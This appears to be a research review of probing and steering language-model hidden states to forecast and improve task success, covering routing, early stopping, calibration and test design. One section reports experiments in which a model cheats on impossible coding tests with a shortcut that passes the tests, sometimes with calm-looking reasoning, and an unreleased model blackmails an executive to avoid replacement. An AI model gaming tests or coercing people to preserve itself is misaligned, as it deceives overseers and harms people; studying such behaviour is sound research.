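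Adding any large enough vector to a model's internal state changes the text it writes, so a change in the results means little without controls. Adding random vectors of the same length shows the effect of an arbitrary disturbance. But a model may be insensitive to most random directions, in which case a direction with a known but unrelated meaning is a stricter comparison. Researchers also need to try several strengths, both adding and subtracting the vector, because a weak change may do nothing and a strong one may ruin the output. They also have to check for general damage, for example by counting how many of the steered model's programs still compile, because a model that produces nonsense will fail more often whatever the direction means.

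In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers took problems with both right and wrong attempts and blended hidden states from a correct attempt into a new one. With an equal blend, the accuracy of the 3B model fell from 65% to 0% because its output became incoherent. The researchers treat this as their strongest evidence that the error signal is not causal, but an intervention that destroys the output can't test whether one direction within the state matters. Subtracting only the error direction left the 3B model at 65% and raised the 7B model from 33% to 47%. The 7B model's gain was from 5 to 7 correct answers out of 15, and 15 answers are far too few to settle the question.

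### Steering "desperation" on impossible tasks

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports a positive result from experiments on the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 emotion words and had the model write short stories about characters who felt each emotion. They then ran the stories back through the model and extracted a direction for each emotion from the model's hidden states. They did not use attempts labelled by outcome to find these directions.

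The researchers then gave the model programming tasks with requirements that no legitimate solution could meet. In one, it had to write a function that sums a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. The model then identified a mathematical property that all the test cases shared, and used a shortcut that passed the tests but would give wrong answers on other lists. The value along the "desperate" direction was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating and fell once the tests passed.

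Failed tests might explain that pattern by both raising the value and making cheating more likely. So the researchers steered the model at several strengths across a set of similar tasks. Steering towards "desperate" made it cheat more often, and steering towards "calm" made it cheat less often.

General damage to the model probably doesn't explain the increase, because finding a shortcut that passes the tests takes skill. It could more easily explain the decrease under "calm", since a damaged model might fail to find the shortcut. Showing that the model still solves ordinary programming tasks under "calm" would rule this out.

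Anthropic also steered an early, unreleased version of the model in scenarios where it could blackmail a company executive over an affair to avoid being replaced. Without steering, it did so 22% of the time. Steering with the "desperate" direction raised this rate, and steering with "calm" lowered it. Other emotions had different effects, which suggests that the meaning of the direction matters. Testing only one steering strength would have missed how the effect of "anger" changed. Moderate steering increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model revealed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage.

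These experiments are good evidence that a direction in the hidden states can influence what a model does, but much weaker evidence that it can forecast ordinary failures. On the impossible tasks, no honest attempt could succeed, so steering changed how the model responded to failure rather than whether it could solve the problem. The value also rose after each failed test, but this may only reflect failures already visible in the text. Testing whether the value forecasts cheating would require comparing unsteered attempts at the same task, with the same number of failed tests, to see whether higher values come before cheating.

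Hidden states might contain information here that the text lacks. Steering away from "calm" produced cheating with outbursts in capital letters. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the reasoning sometimes looked composed and methodical, so a reader looking for signs of distress would miss those cases. However, the researchers had added the desperation artificially, and an unsteered attempt with a high value for "desperate" might look different.

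### A direction that breaks code but doesn't repair it

Steering has been much less successful at turning wrong answers into right ones. Miglani and colleagues tried it on diffusion models, which can still revise a program while writing it. Their probes could distinguish working programs from broken ones even when the differences were small. For DiffuCoder-7B, the AUROC was 0.670 on 392 programs that the researchers had altered slightly, for example by replacing "<" with "<=".

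In the main steering test, the unsteered model solved 43.3% of the tasks on the first try. Steering in ten random directions gave an average of 42.9%. Steering towards the states of passing programs lowered the rate to 38.8%, and steering towards those of failing programs lowered it to 29.8%.

A second test used 30 tasks and also counted how many programs compiled. Some pushes applied to every position in the answer, and others only to positions the model had not yet filled in. The researchers also trained a separate direction to make the tokens of correct reference programs more likely.

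| Change to the hidden states | Programs that passed | Programs that compiled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 26 |
| Towards passing, all positions | 14 | 24 |
| Towards failing, all positions | 5 | 16 |
| Towards passing, unfilled positions | 15 | 25 |
| Towards failing, unfilled positions | 10 | 21 |
| Random direction, all positions | 15 | 22 |
| Opposite of random direction, all positions | 14 | 24 |
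| Trained direction, all positions | 5 | 9 |

The probe's direction affects the model's output, since pushing the model's state along it towards failure did far more harm than a random push of the same size. Much of that harm was general damage to the code, as only 16 programs compiled, compared with 26 without steering. Among the programs that compiled, 31% passed with steering and 58% without, but these samples are small.

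With 30 tasks, a success rate of 50% has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so the second test could have missed a moderate gain. The first test also showed no sign of a gain. Miglani and colleagues suggest that a single direction for "correct" may be too coarse to repair a program. Failed programs need different fixes, such as a different boundary condition, a missing update or a new algorithm. The direction may reflect that something is wrong without containing the correction.

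They also added random noise to DiffuCoder's hidden states. The probe's AUROC fell, but the share of tasks the model solved stayed fairly stable, so the model could evidently still write working code when the probe could no longer detect the signal well.

### Seven ways to choose a direction

Kirin tried to improve the answers of Ouro-RLTT, the looped model whose first 48 tokens had carried some information about success. He first checked that adding a direction at zero strength left the output exactly unchanged. Greater strengths had larger effects, which reached the output and lasted about 32 tokens.

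He then chose directions in seven ways. Four came directly from probes or averages: a probe's weights, a rescaled version of them, the gradient of a probe's score, and the difference between the average states of successful and unsuccessful answers. In the other three, small trained networks called adapters produced the push. The output changed, but success on held-out questions did not consistently improve.

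The best test of the seven used an adapter trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for good answers. The rewards rose during training. On 12 held-out tasks with four attempts each, the model succeeded in 23 of 48 attempts (47.9%) with the adapter, 22 (45.8%) with a random direction of the same size and 21 (43.8%) without steering. Without the random direction for comparison, the adapter might have looked like a slight improvement.

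This is weak evidence that steering cannot work. Several of the tests used only six tasks, and the pushes were small and applied only at the end of the prompt, so their effect faded before most answers were finished. The directions also came from older probes than the one that predicted success from the first 48 tokens, so nobody has tested whether the signal that probe found affects the outcome.

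Kirin also trained a small set of weights added to the model so that it would answer correctly when a fixed direction was added and incorrectly when it was subtracted. On 90 new questions, adding the direction changed the success rate by 0.8 percentage points, with an interval from −3.6 to 5.0. In a control model trained with the signs shuffled, the success rate changed by −1.1 points. Training also made the two models less accurate without the direction, by 9.4 and 7.2 points respectively.

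In another experiment, he disturbed the hidden states partway through the computation and let several branches continue, hoping that some would reach new correct answers. On four tasks, ordinary sampling produced a correct answer in 75% of cases, compared with 61% for the disturbed branches.

Kirin cites a successful attempt by Sun and colleagues, who improved a model's results on long problems by steering it along the paths that its hidden states take during reasoning. A failed steering experiment therefore rules out only the direction, layer, positions and strengths that the researchers tried.

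### What a forecast at token t should match

Researchers can measure how likely an attempt is to succeed without finding any direction. They cut it after token t, let the model continue from there many times, and count how often it reaches the correct answer. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, call this the success probability:

f_t = P(correct final answer | prompt and the first t tokens).

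With the sampling settings and token limit fixed, this is the best possible forecast at t. If s_t is a probe's score, its average squared error splits into two parts:

average of (s_t − outcome)² = average of (s_t − f_t)² + average of f_t(1 − f_t).

If continuations from s_t succeed 70% of the time and the probe predicts 0.5, its expected squared error is 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25. A better probe could remove the 0.04, which is the squared gap between 0.5 and 0.7, but not the 0.21, which comes from randomness in the continuations. Resampling therefore shows whether a probe does badly because it misses a signal or because the outcome is still undecided. David, whose probe read the first four tokens, suggests resampling continuations to strengthen the case that such a probe detects more than stylistic markers.

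In one of Ko and colleagues' examples, Llama-3.1-8B had to add the distinct prime factors of 1,092, which is 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13. It wrote 2 × 2 × 7 × 7 × 13 and answered 22 rather than 25. The success probability fell sharply at the first wrong factor. A good forecast just before that token should have given a fairly high chance of success, even though the attempt failed.

To test whether such tokens matter, the researchers resampled failed attempts from just before and just after the first sharp drop. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of grade-school maths problems, 60% of new continuations succeeded when started just before the token and 23% when started just after it. These continuations were independent of the ones used to find the drop. Unlike steering along a probe's direction, resampling changes a specific token and shows its effect on the outcome.

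The estimates are noisy and take a lot of computation. With 64 continuations, the standard error is about 0.06 when the true success rate is 0.5. Ko and colleagues counted a drop only if it was at least 0.1 plus 1.645 standard errors of the difference, and they used over 4,000 hours of GPU time on 1,610 model-problem pairs. Even with this threshold, 9% to 48% of the drops they report, depending on the model, occurred at tokens that the model was at least 99% certain to choose. These drops can't be real and are probably sampling noise. The probability of success before a token is an average over all possible next tokens, so choosing one with 99% of the weight can lower it by at most 0.01. If the true rate stayed at 0.5, noise alone would produce a large enough drop at roughly one position in 350, and an answer can have hundreds of positions.

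Success probabilities also tend to rise in successful attempts simply because those attempts are selected for succeeding. In the counting problem, the model writes "but" with probability 0.75 and "so" otherwise. Attempts succeed 90% of the time after "but" and 10% of the time after "so", which makes the average success probability 0.7 before the word is written. After the word, the average is 0.87 among attempts that eventually succeed and 0.30 among those that fail. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) proves that the average over attempts selected for eventual success can never fall from one token to the next. A rising average curve in successful attempts is therefore not evidence of a sudden insight.

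The probability that an attempt will succeed also differs from whether the model could give the right answer now. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) took 24 partly finished attempts in which the model gave the correct answer when forced to stop. Twelve had originally gone on to end incorrectly, and the other twelve, matched for difficulty, had ended correctly. The researchers continued each one eight times. In the group that had gone wrong, 48 of 96 continuations succeeded, compared with 94 of 96 in the other group. A probe that only checked the current answer would rate all 24 as correct and miss this difference.

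### Continue or start again

A rise in the success probability can also come from the token limit. Bulut cut attempts by Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 at points from token 16 to token 8,192. From each point, he let the model write up to 1,024 more tokens of reasoning, with another 512 reserved for the answer. In several of Ministral-3's attempts, continuations suddenly began to succeed halfway through, because the remaining work then fit within the limit. When he allowed 4,096 tokens, the model solved the same problems from the first 16 tokens.

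Other researchers avoid this by reducing the allowance as the attempt gets longer, so that every continuation has the same total limit. Bulut kept the allowance fixed and added restarts. He had each model attempt the problem again from nothing, with limits of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, and estimated the values in between. The advantage of the existing text is

advantage at t = success rate when continuing from t with B more tokens − success rate of a restart with t + B tokens.

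For example, he would compare continuing a 3,072-token opening for 1,024 more tokens with a fresh attempt of 4,096 tokens. If the fresh attempt does equally well, the opening was no more useful than the same amount of new writing.

The test covered 89 MATH problems on both models, for 178 problem–model pairs. Bulut looked for openings from which at least 75% of continuations succeeded and which beat a restart by at least 50 percentage points. A pair didn't count if a 4,096-token restart solved the problem at least 75% of the time. Only one pair met these conditions, where continuing after 896 tokens beat restarting by 75 percentage points.

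That count may understate how common valuable openings are. In 84 pairs, the model never reached the 75% threshold, and in 43 it did so within the first 16 tokens. Only the other 51 pairs left much room for value to build up during the attempt. The margin of 50 points is also hard to meet. With four continuations per point, a model with a true success rate of 50% will reach 75% or more about 31% of the time.

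A direct comparison gives a more favourable result. Bulut examined 13 of Ministral-3's attempts that had reached the threshold only at the last point tested. For nine of them, he had measured restarts that matched the total number of tokens exactly. Continuing beat restarting in all nine, with a median advantage of 31 points. The other four would have needed 9,216-token restarts for an exact match. Against 8,192-token restarts, continuing won twice and tied twice.

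These attempts entered the comparison because their continuations did well, which may exaggerate the advantage. Some of the advantage is probably real, since Bulut ran four extra continuations to confirm the high success rates. But the largest restart reached the 75% threshold in 11 of the 13 cases, so the existing text mostly let the model reach the same success rate with fewer tokens, rather than solve problems it could not have solved from scratch.

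The success probability at token t therefore depends on both what the model has written and how many tokens remain.

Many attempts also remain undecided for a long time. Bulut found 148 points from which one to three of the four continuations succeeded, and ran four more from each. Of the eight continuations, at most two succeeded at 55 points, at least six at 38, and three to five at the other 55. Bulut had not used the four new continuations to select the points, and at 58% of the points they also gave a mixture of successes and failures. When the true success rate at a point is close to one half, a probe that confidently predicts success or failure is wrong about the odds, even if the attempt ends as predicted.

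## Whether the predictions improve decisions

A forecast is useful if people who act on it get better results than they would without it, and the kind they need depends on the decision. A task-level forecast is enough to choose a model and a token limit before an attempt starts. Deciding whether to restart a running attempt requires an attempt-level forecast, because restarting helps only if the current attempt is going worse than a new one would.

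### Sending each question to a suitable model

Lugoloobi and colleagues used their prompt probes to choose among five options for each question: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium or high effort. Each option has its own probe, which estimates the probability p̂ that the most common of five answers will be correct. The router picks the option with the highest value of

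p̂ − λ·ĉ,

where ĉ is the option's average cost, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much accuracy the operator will give up to save money. Suppose the probes give an expensive option (ĉ = 1) a probability of 0.95 and a cheap one (ĉ = 0.1) a probability of 0.80. With λ = 0.1, the values are 0.85 and 0.79, and the router picks the expensive option. With λ = 0.2, they are 0.75 and 0.78, and it picks the cheap one.

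The table shows results on MATH. The router's costs include having every candidate model read the question.

| Choice | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 82.7% | $3.28 |
| GPT-OSS, low effort | 86.6% | $4.00 |
| GPT-OSS, medium effort | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 91.4% | $18.43 |
| GPT-OSS, high effort | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Router, λ = 1 | 89.2% | $5.56 |
| Router, λ = 0.1 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
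| Router, λ = 0 | 93.1% | $26.18 |
| Perfect hindsight | 95.7% | $6.44 |

At λ = 0.1, the router matched the best single model and cost 69% less. But high effort is poor value on MATH, so using medium effort for everything would have saved almost as much. The router scored 0.7 percentage points higher than medium effort and cost 7% more.

The cheap end of the table better shows what the probes contribute. Sending a random 20% of questions to medium effort and the rest to low effort would also cost $5.56 and get about 87.6% right. The router got 89.2% right for the same price, so using the probes to choose the questions added about 1.6 percentage points. At the expensive end, the router beat every individual model, which no random mixture could do. A simpler version with two models sent a question to GPT-OSS at medium effort only if the probe gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B less than a 0.6 chance of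 answering correctly. This matched the accuracy of using GPT-OSS at medium effort for every question and cost 17% less.

The gains were less consistent on other benchmarks. On the 30 problems of AIME-2025, the router matched high effort's 93.3% accuracy for $1.13 instead of $1.74. When Lugoloobi and colleagues set it to save more, it reached 83.3% for $0.54, but medium effort alone did equally well for $0.49. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone got 94.5% right for $0.43, while the router cost $0.47 for the same accuracy. Routing helps little when one model is both cheap and nearly as good as the others.

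Lugoloobi and colleagues attribute the gap between the router and perfect hindsight to the quality of the probes. Better probes would surely narrow the gap, but they could not close it, because the hindsight policy chooses a model after seeing which ones produced a correct majority vote, including by luck. If two models each solve a question half the time, independently, at least one will succeed 75% of the time, and the hindsight policy gets all of those cases right. A perfect task-level forecast would give both models a 50% chance, so a router using it to choose one would be right only half the time.

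A task-level forecast also does not help when most tasks benefit from the same choice. Kirin trained a probe on the prompt to decide how many times the looped model Ouro-RLTT should run its layers for each question. The model solved 38% of logic questions with one loop and 84% with two, but additional loops made little difference. The probe did not clearly beat assigning the same mix of loop counts to questions at random at any of 19 budgets, although the test had only 50 questions.

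### When only the average matters

Developers want to follow a model's benchmark scores during training, which doesn't require knowing which questions it will fail. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained probes on saved versions of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3. The probes use the model's hidden states on each prompt to predict its success rate on that question, and averaging these predictions gives an estimate of the benchmark score. This cut each evaluation from about 47 minutes to 3. Preparing the probe took 8.4 hours, so the method starts to save time at about the twelfth evaluation.

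A linear probe was barely better than chance at ranking questions (average AUROC 0.58). The method uses a small transformer that reads the states of all layers, and this transformer reached 0.79. A transformer trained on an early version of the model still scored about 0.75 on the final version.

However, AUROC is the wrong measure for this purpose, because it only measures how well a probe ranks questions. If some of a probe's predictions are too high and others too low, the errors mostly cancel in the average, even when the ranking is poor. A probe whose predictions are all too low can miss an improvement in the overall score despite ranking the questions perfectly. Liu and colleagues therefore also measured the error in the estimated score and compared it with the error from running the model on 2% of the questions, which takes about as long as using the probe over 50 evaluations. On HumanEval,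 a set of programming problems, the probe was off by 0.026 and the small sample by 0.231. The small sample was easy to beat, because 2% of the 64-problem test set is about one problem.

### Good rankings with bad probabilities

Probabilities are *calibrated* if they match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of cases scored 0.7 succeed. Suppose a cheap model attempts 200 problems. A probe gives 100 of them a score of 0.9, and the model solves 80. The probe gives the other 100 a score of 0.6, and the model solves 10. The AUROC is good, at 0.85, but the scores are badly calibrated.

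The probe ranks the problems well, but its probabilities are less accurate than a constant prediction of 0.45, the overall success rate. Its Brier score (the average squared error, where lower is better) is 0.255, while the constant prediction would score 0.248.

If the operator sends only problems with a score below 0.5 to a stronger model, they will all stay with the cheap model, which will fail on 90 of the 100 harder ones. Changing the scores of 0.9 to 0.8 and the scores of 0.6 to 0.1 sends the harder problems to the stronger model and lowers the Brier score to 0.125, while the AUROC remains 0.85.

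Lugoloobi and colleagues correct their probes' scores with Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and b, on validation data and turns a raw score z into the probability σ(a·z + b). This matters for routing because the rule compares probabilities from different probes. If the probabilities for an expensive model are always 0.1 too high, the router will use that model too often, even if each probe ranks every problem its model solves above every problem it fails. The correction is only reliable for problems similar to the validation data.

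A predictor can get better at ranking attempts without giving more accurate probabilities. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted whether attempts by 17 agents would succeed, first using only the success rate of the other attempts at each task. Adding the agent's behaviour in the current attempt raised the pooled AUROC from 0.894 to 0.923, but the Brier score stayed at 0.103.

### Six chances to stop an attempt

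Ruan and colleagues used their probes on agents in TextCraft and WebShop to stop attempts early. After each of the first six steps, a probe gives the attempt a failure score, and the system stops the attempt if the score exceeds that step's threshold. They call this a cascade. The user chooses what share of successful attempts must pass all six checks, for example 90%.

The six thresholds can't be set separately, because the losses add up in a way that depends on which attempts each check stops. If two checks each let 98% of successful attempts continue, the pair lets 98% continue when both stop the same attempts, but only 96% when they stop different ones. Ruan and colleagues therefore search over combinations:

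1. They consider six possible survival rates for each check, from 85% to 100%, which gives 6⁶ = 46,656 combinations.
2. For each combination, they use 20% of the tasks to set the thresholds. Each threshold must be high enough that a lower confidence bound on the check's survival rate meets the chosen value.
3. They simulate every combination on another 20% of the tasks and keep those whose overall survival rate is at least two points above the user's target.
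4. They choose the combination that saves the most tokens and test it on the remaining 60%. If none qualifies, the system stops nothing.

The table shows the share of generated tokens saved, averaged over 20 random splits of the tasks. The scores combined the probe with features of the agent's behaviour, but the probe alone did equally well.

| Environment and model | Cascade, 90% target | Best single check, 90% target | Cascade, 95% target |
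|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 40.1% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7% | 22.0% | 17.2% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% | 29.9% | 26.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9% | 19.2% | 20.6% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 2.8% | 13.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 8.3% | 41.5% |

Using six checks helps most when the signal appears late, as in WebShop, because the search can leave the first checks almost inactive. Probes on hidden states also saved more tokens than classifiers based on behaviour alone. At the 95% target for Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, the probe saved 41.6% of tokens and the behaviour classifier saved 9.9%.

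The survival rate was close to the target on average but could fall below it in a single run. In a separate test on TextCraft with Qwen-2.5-7B, it missed the 90% target in four of 20 divisions of the data. A guarantee requires fixing the thresholds and testing them once on new data. Certifying a 99% target with 95% confidence takes at least 299 successful attempts, all of which must survive. If the true survival rate were only 99%, the chance that n successful attempts would all survive would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. If the cascade stops one of them, the requirement rises to 473 successful attempts.

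This requirement doesn't depend on how good the probe is, and weak agents need many attempts to meet it. In ALFWorld, the simulated household, Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in 106 of 477 attempts. At that rate, 299 successes would take about 1,350 attempts. The cascade had little data there and stopped very few attempts, saving only 4.3% of tokens at the 90% target.

### Keeping 90% of successes by giving up on hard tasks

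A cascade can meet its target without distinguishing between attempts at the same task. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks ten times each. It succeeds in nine of ten attempts at each of 50 easy tasks and one of ten at each of 50 hard tasks, for a total of 450 + 50 = 500 successes. A cascade that identifies the hard tasks and stops every attempt at them after one step keeps 450 successes, exactly 90%. If all attempts are equally long, it saves almost half of the tokens.

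This cascade works very well by the measure that Ruan and colleagues use, but it reduces the number of tasks the agent solves at least once from all 100 to 50. An operator who wants as many correct purchases as possible from a stream of one-off requests may accept that, but one with a fixed list of bugs to fix would not.

Ruan and colleagues report survival only for all successful attempts combined, so it is unknown how much of the measured savings comes from dropping hard tasks. They also measured only the tokens saved, not what an operator could achieve by using those tokens for new attempts.

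### Spending a fixed number of tokens

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested whether the predictions improve decisions by replaying recorded attempts at SWE-bench tasks. At each turn, a policy picks an unsolved task and receives the outcome of one of that task's recorded attempts, drawn at random. The tokens used in that attempt count against a budget. The policy's score is the number of different tasks it solves before the budget runs out.

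One policy, Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible success rates for each task. The range starts from another model's results on that task and narrows as outcomes arrive. At each turn, the policy draws a random rate from each task's range, divides it by the task's average token use and attempts the task with the highest result. With a budget of 2 million tokens, Qwen3.6 solved 162 tasks under this policy, 53 when it took the tasks in turn, and 173 under a policy given every task's true success rate.

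Much of this advantage comes from choosing tasks that need few tokens. Solving 162 tasks with 2 million tokens works out to about 12,300 tokens per solved task, compared with 37,700 when taking them in turn. The policy was also given each task's true average token use from the full record, which an operator wouldn't know for new tasks, and the budget excludes the tokens used in the other model's attempts. The forecasts came from that model's results, so the experiment doesn't show that a prompt probe would do as well.

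A misleading task-level forecast can be worse than none. On attempts by Qwen3-Coder-480B, starting from the results of older Llama models led to 46.1 solved tasks, compared with 52.5 when starting with no information.

The researchers then tested stopping attempts early, using Laguna's recorded attempts. The rebuilt Automata, which monitors the agent's behaviour, decided after five steps whether to stop each attempt. Adding it to Thompson sampling reduced the number of solved tasks by 0.6 to 4.2, depending on the budget, but none of these reductions was statistically distinguishable from zero. Stopping attempts without also choosing which tasks to try solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than Thompson sampling and was no better than taking the tasks in turn.

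In simulations, stopping began to help when a monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.93 with a budget of 5 million tokens and 0.84 with 10 million. Real monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55 this early. For Qwen3-Coder-480B, even a perfect monitor made no improvement at budgets from 2 to 10 million tokens.

Once a policy has chosen promising tasks, a monitor must be more accurate to be useful, because the choice of tasks has already removed most of the failures it could catch. In a simplified case, suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at tasks it solves nine times in ten, and a monitor flags 70% of failures and 30% of successes, for an AUROC of 0.70. It flags 7 failures and 27 successes. Stopping these 34 attempts after a tenth of their tokens saves enough tokens for 30.6 new attempts, of which about 27.5 will succeed, barely replacing the 27 successes that were stopped. On tasks that the agent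 solves half the time, the monitor would need an AUROC of only 0.55 to break even.

### Can both results be right?

The savings of up to 60% are compatible with the failure of early stopping in the replay, because the two studies measure different outcomes. Ruan and colleagues measure how many tokens a system can save if it may lose 10% of its successes. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues test whether the saved tokens lead to more solved tasks than a policy that already uses task difficulty. A cascade that mainly recognises hard tasks would save many tokens but solve no more tasks than that policy.

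The agents differ as well, and the outcome of a short TextCraft or WebShop attempt may depend far more on its first steps than the outcome of a long coding attempt does. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues describe FailFast–RestartSmart, a system for long coding attempts. It raises no alarms in the first 20 steps, then restarts attempts that look unpromising. It reportedly uses 15% to 20% fewer tokens with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Stopping an attempt later saves fewer tokens, but the signal is stronger by then.

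The monitors also differed, but that probably explains less. Although hidden states were better predictors than behaviour in the cascade, the probes on Laguna's and Qwen3.6's hidden states were also close to chance within tasks over the first ten steps. Replacing Automata with such a probe would therefore be unlikely to bring the monitor near 0.84.

### Choosing among finished answers

An operator who can generate several complete answers to the same task can use a probe to select one. The probe has to rank the answers, but it doesn't have to forecast success, because it can be applied after each answer is finished.

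He et al. sampled 32 attempts per question and returned the one that scored highest on their probe for the last phase of reasoning. Compared with single answers, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 79.3% to 87.3% on GSM8K, from 42.0% to 46.6% on MATH, and from 74.6% to 92.0% on logical deduction. The MATH test set had only 150 problems, so the gain there could be due to chance.

A higher within-question AUROC didn't always lead to better answer selection. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, probes with AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.68 both gave 80.7% accuracy. AUROC measures how well a probe ranks right answers above wrong ones across all pairs, but selection depends only on which answer the probe ranks first. Also, no probe can help on a question where all 32 answers are wrong.

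He et al. compare their probe with other probes. Majority voting is a tougher baseline, and it needs no hidden states. In experiments by Lugoloobi et al., taking the most common of five answers raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MATH to 58.3%, from 52.5% with a single greedy answer.

Kirin used a probe to choose one of four answers to each logic question, and compared it with a selector that used only simple features, such as the answer's length and whether it reached the token limit. On the 39 questions with both correct and incorrect answers, the probe chose a correct one 34 times and the simple selector 35 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. Most of these questions had an answer without a readable conclusion, and avoiding it was often enough to choose correctly. When Kirin resampled until all four answers were readable, the probe was right on 27 of 32 questions and the simple selector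 on 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Acting before the answers are finished

A probe could save tokens by choosing among answers before they are finished. Kirin sampled six answers to each of 180 hard logic questions, kept the two that scored highest after 80 tokens, finished both and returned the one with the higher final score. This solved 45.6% of the questions, more than at least 95% of random choices made at the same point, so the early scores carried useful information. Finishing three answers and choosing among them by probe score solved 40.6% and used slightly fewer tokens (814 per question instead of 868). The interval for the difference in accuracy ran from −2.2 to +12.2 percentage points, so choosing early may not have been better.

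He and colleagues intervened when an attempt's score fell below a level typical of successful attempts, pushing the model's hidden state along the probe's direction. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 79.3% to 84.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 47.3% on MATH. Across the two sets, steering corrected 23 wrong answers and made 7 correct ones wrong, a difference that chance would not easily produce. Kirin's steering experiments, by contrast, failed. On logical deduction, steering corrected 11 answers and made 10 wrong. He and colleagues report a comparison only with unsteered answers, so it is unclear whether a random push of the same size would have worked too.

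### Declining to answer

When a wrong answer is worse than none, a system can give only the answers that its probe scores highest. Kirin tested this on 614 answers to logic questions. When the system gave the top-ranked 70%, 92.6% were correct if the ranking used both hidden states and surface features, compared with 88.4% if it used surface features alone, a drop from about 50 wrong answers to 32. The probe was often applied to text in which the model had already stated its conclusion, but that is no disadvantage when deciding whether to trust an answer.

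A good ranking is enough if the system only has to give a fixed share of its answers, but keeping its error rate below 5% requires calibrated probabilities or a threshold tested on similar questions.

The probe on the first 48 tokens was less useful here. Kirin compared it with a baseline that used the length of four finished answers to each question, the model's confidence, how many of the answers agreed, and some facts about the question. Adding the probe to this baseline made no measurable difference on logic questions or GSM8K. The probe still ranked correct answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.69, among logic answers that agreed with all the other readable answers to the same question. But only 36 of those 1,855 answers were wrong, so it had very few errors to catch.

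## Designing a test that separates correlation from forecasting

Suppose a team wants to know whether a model's hidden state 64 tokens into a coding task can forecast whether that attempt will succeed. The nearest evidence is from mathematics, where Bulut's reconstruction of the four-token probe had an AUROC after 64 tokens of 0.582 pooled and 0.481 within tasks. A probe he trained after subtracting each problem's average state reached 0.532 within tasks (interval 0.502 to 0.565). If coding is similar, the team is looking for an effect about 0.03 above chance, and a small design mistake could create or hide an effect that size.

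### The moment, the outcome and the population

The team reads the hidden state at the 64th token of every attempt, because a position set as a percentage of the attempt could reveal its length. At that point the model will usually still be restating the problem or planning, but it may occasionally have already written a short program. The probe could then score well by detecting whether the existing code is correct. To prevent this, a script excludes every attempt whose first 64 tokens contain a complete function, and the team reads a sample of the remaining openings before looking at any outcomes. The exclusion rule can use only those 64 tokens, because excluding attempts for something that happens later would select the sample using information that isn't available when the forecast is made.

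An attempt succeeds if its program passes a hidden set of tests within 16,384 tokens. Unfinished attempts count as failures, so with a tight limit, a probe that predicts only the length of the answer could appear to predict whether the code is correct. The team therefore runs a pilot first to confirm that the limit cuts off few attempts, and reports unfinished attempts separately.

The test uses one model, with one set of sampling settings, on a list of tasks that the team fixes in advance. Mixing models would let the probe succeed by recognising the weaker one, and choosing tasks afterwards would let the team report only those where the probe worked. Tasks where every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails contribute nothing to within-task AUROC, so the team can screen them out. For his largest group of problems, Bulut kept those the model solved between one and five times in six short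 trial attempts. The team leaves the screening attempts out of the test, and the result applies to tasks of intermediate difficulty, not to coding tasks in general.

### Splitting by task and choosing a layer

The team uses five-fold cross-validation and keeps all attempts at a task and its near-copies in the same fold, so the probe that scores each attempt wasn't trained on that task. Kirin found that a random split had inflated results in his earlier work because rows built from the same source item ended up in both training and test data.

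The layer should also be chosen using only the training data. Di Cicco did this with nested cross-validation, which compares layers on subsets of the training tasks and uses the test tasks only once, for the final score. Over 50 random splits, this procedure chose layer 30 sixteen times, layer 29 thirteen times and each of the other six layers at least twice. If the coding team instead chose the layer with the best test score, and all 36 layers scored independently at chance, that score would be about 0.52 on average. The real bias would be smaller because neighbouring layers are similar, but the team is looking for a score of only 0.53.

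### Baselines and gains over them

Among attempts at the same task, a baseline that uses only task difficulty scores 0.5, because difficulty is the same for every attempt. The team also needs a text-only baseline, which is a language model fine-tuned on the same training tasks to predict success from the prompt and the same 64 tokens. Without it, the team might credit the hidden states with information that is already in the text.

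For pooled results, a probe on the prompt's final hidden state is a stronger baseline than a few facts about the question. When Kirin added that state to his baseline on the second set of logic questions, the AUROC rose from 0.681 to 0.709. Adding the states over the first 48 tokens raised the AUROC by a further 0.049 (interval 0.008 to 0.089).

The team measures what the hidden state adds with conditional probing, which compares a predictor that uses the baseline alone with one that uses the baseline and hidden state together. This comparison can overstate or understate the gain. Kirin's earlier method compressed 24,576 hidden-state numbers and a handful of baseline features together, which left the baseline features with almost no weight, so the "combined" predictor was in effect a probe on the hidden states alone. On the second set of logic questions, this would have reduced the measured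 gain from 0.053 to 0.002.

Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the opposite error on image classifiers in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*. They tested whether signals about how a network routes its computation help predict its mistakes, beyond what its confidence already predicts. To create a case with a known answer, they replaced the real outcomes with random ones whose probabilities depended only on confidence, so the routing signals could not add any information. Adding those signals still appeared to improve predictions in 308 of 600 tests with a small neural-network probe, but not with a linear probe.

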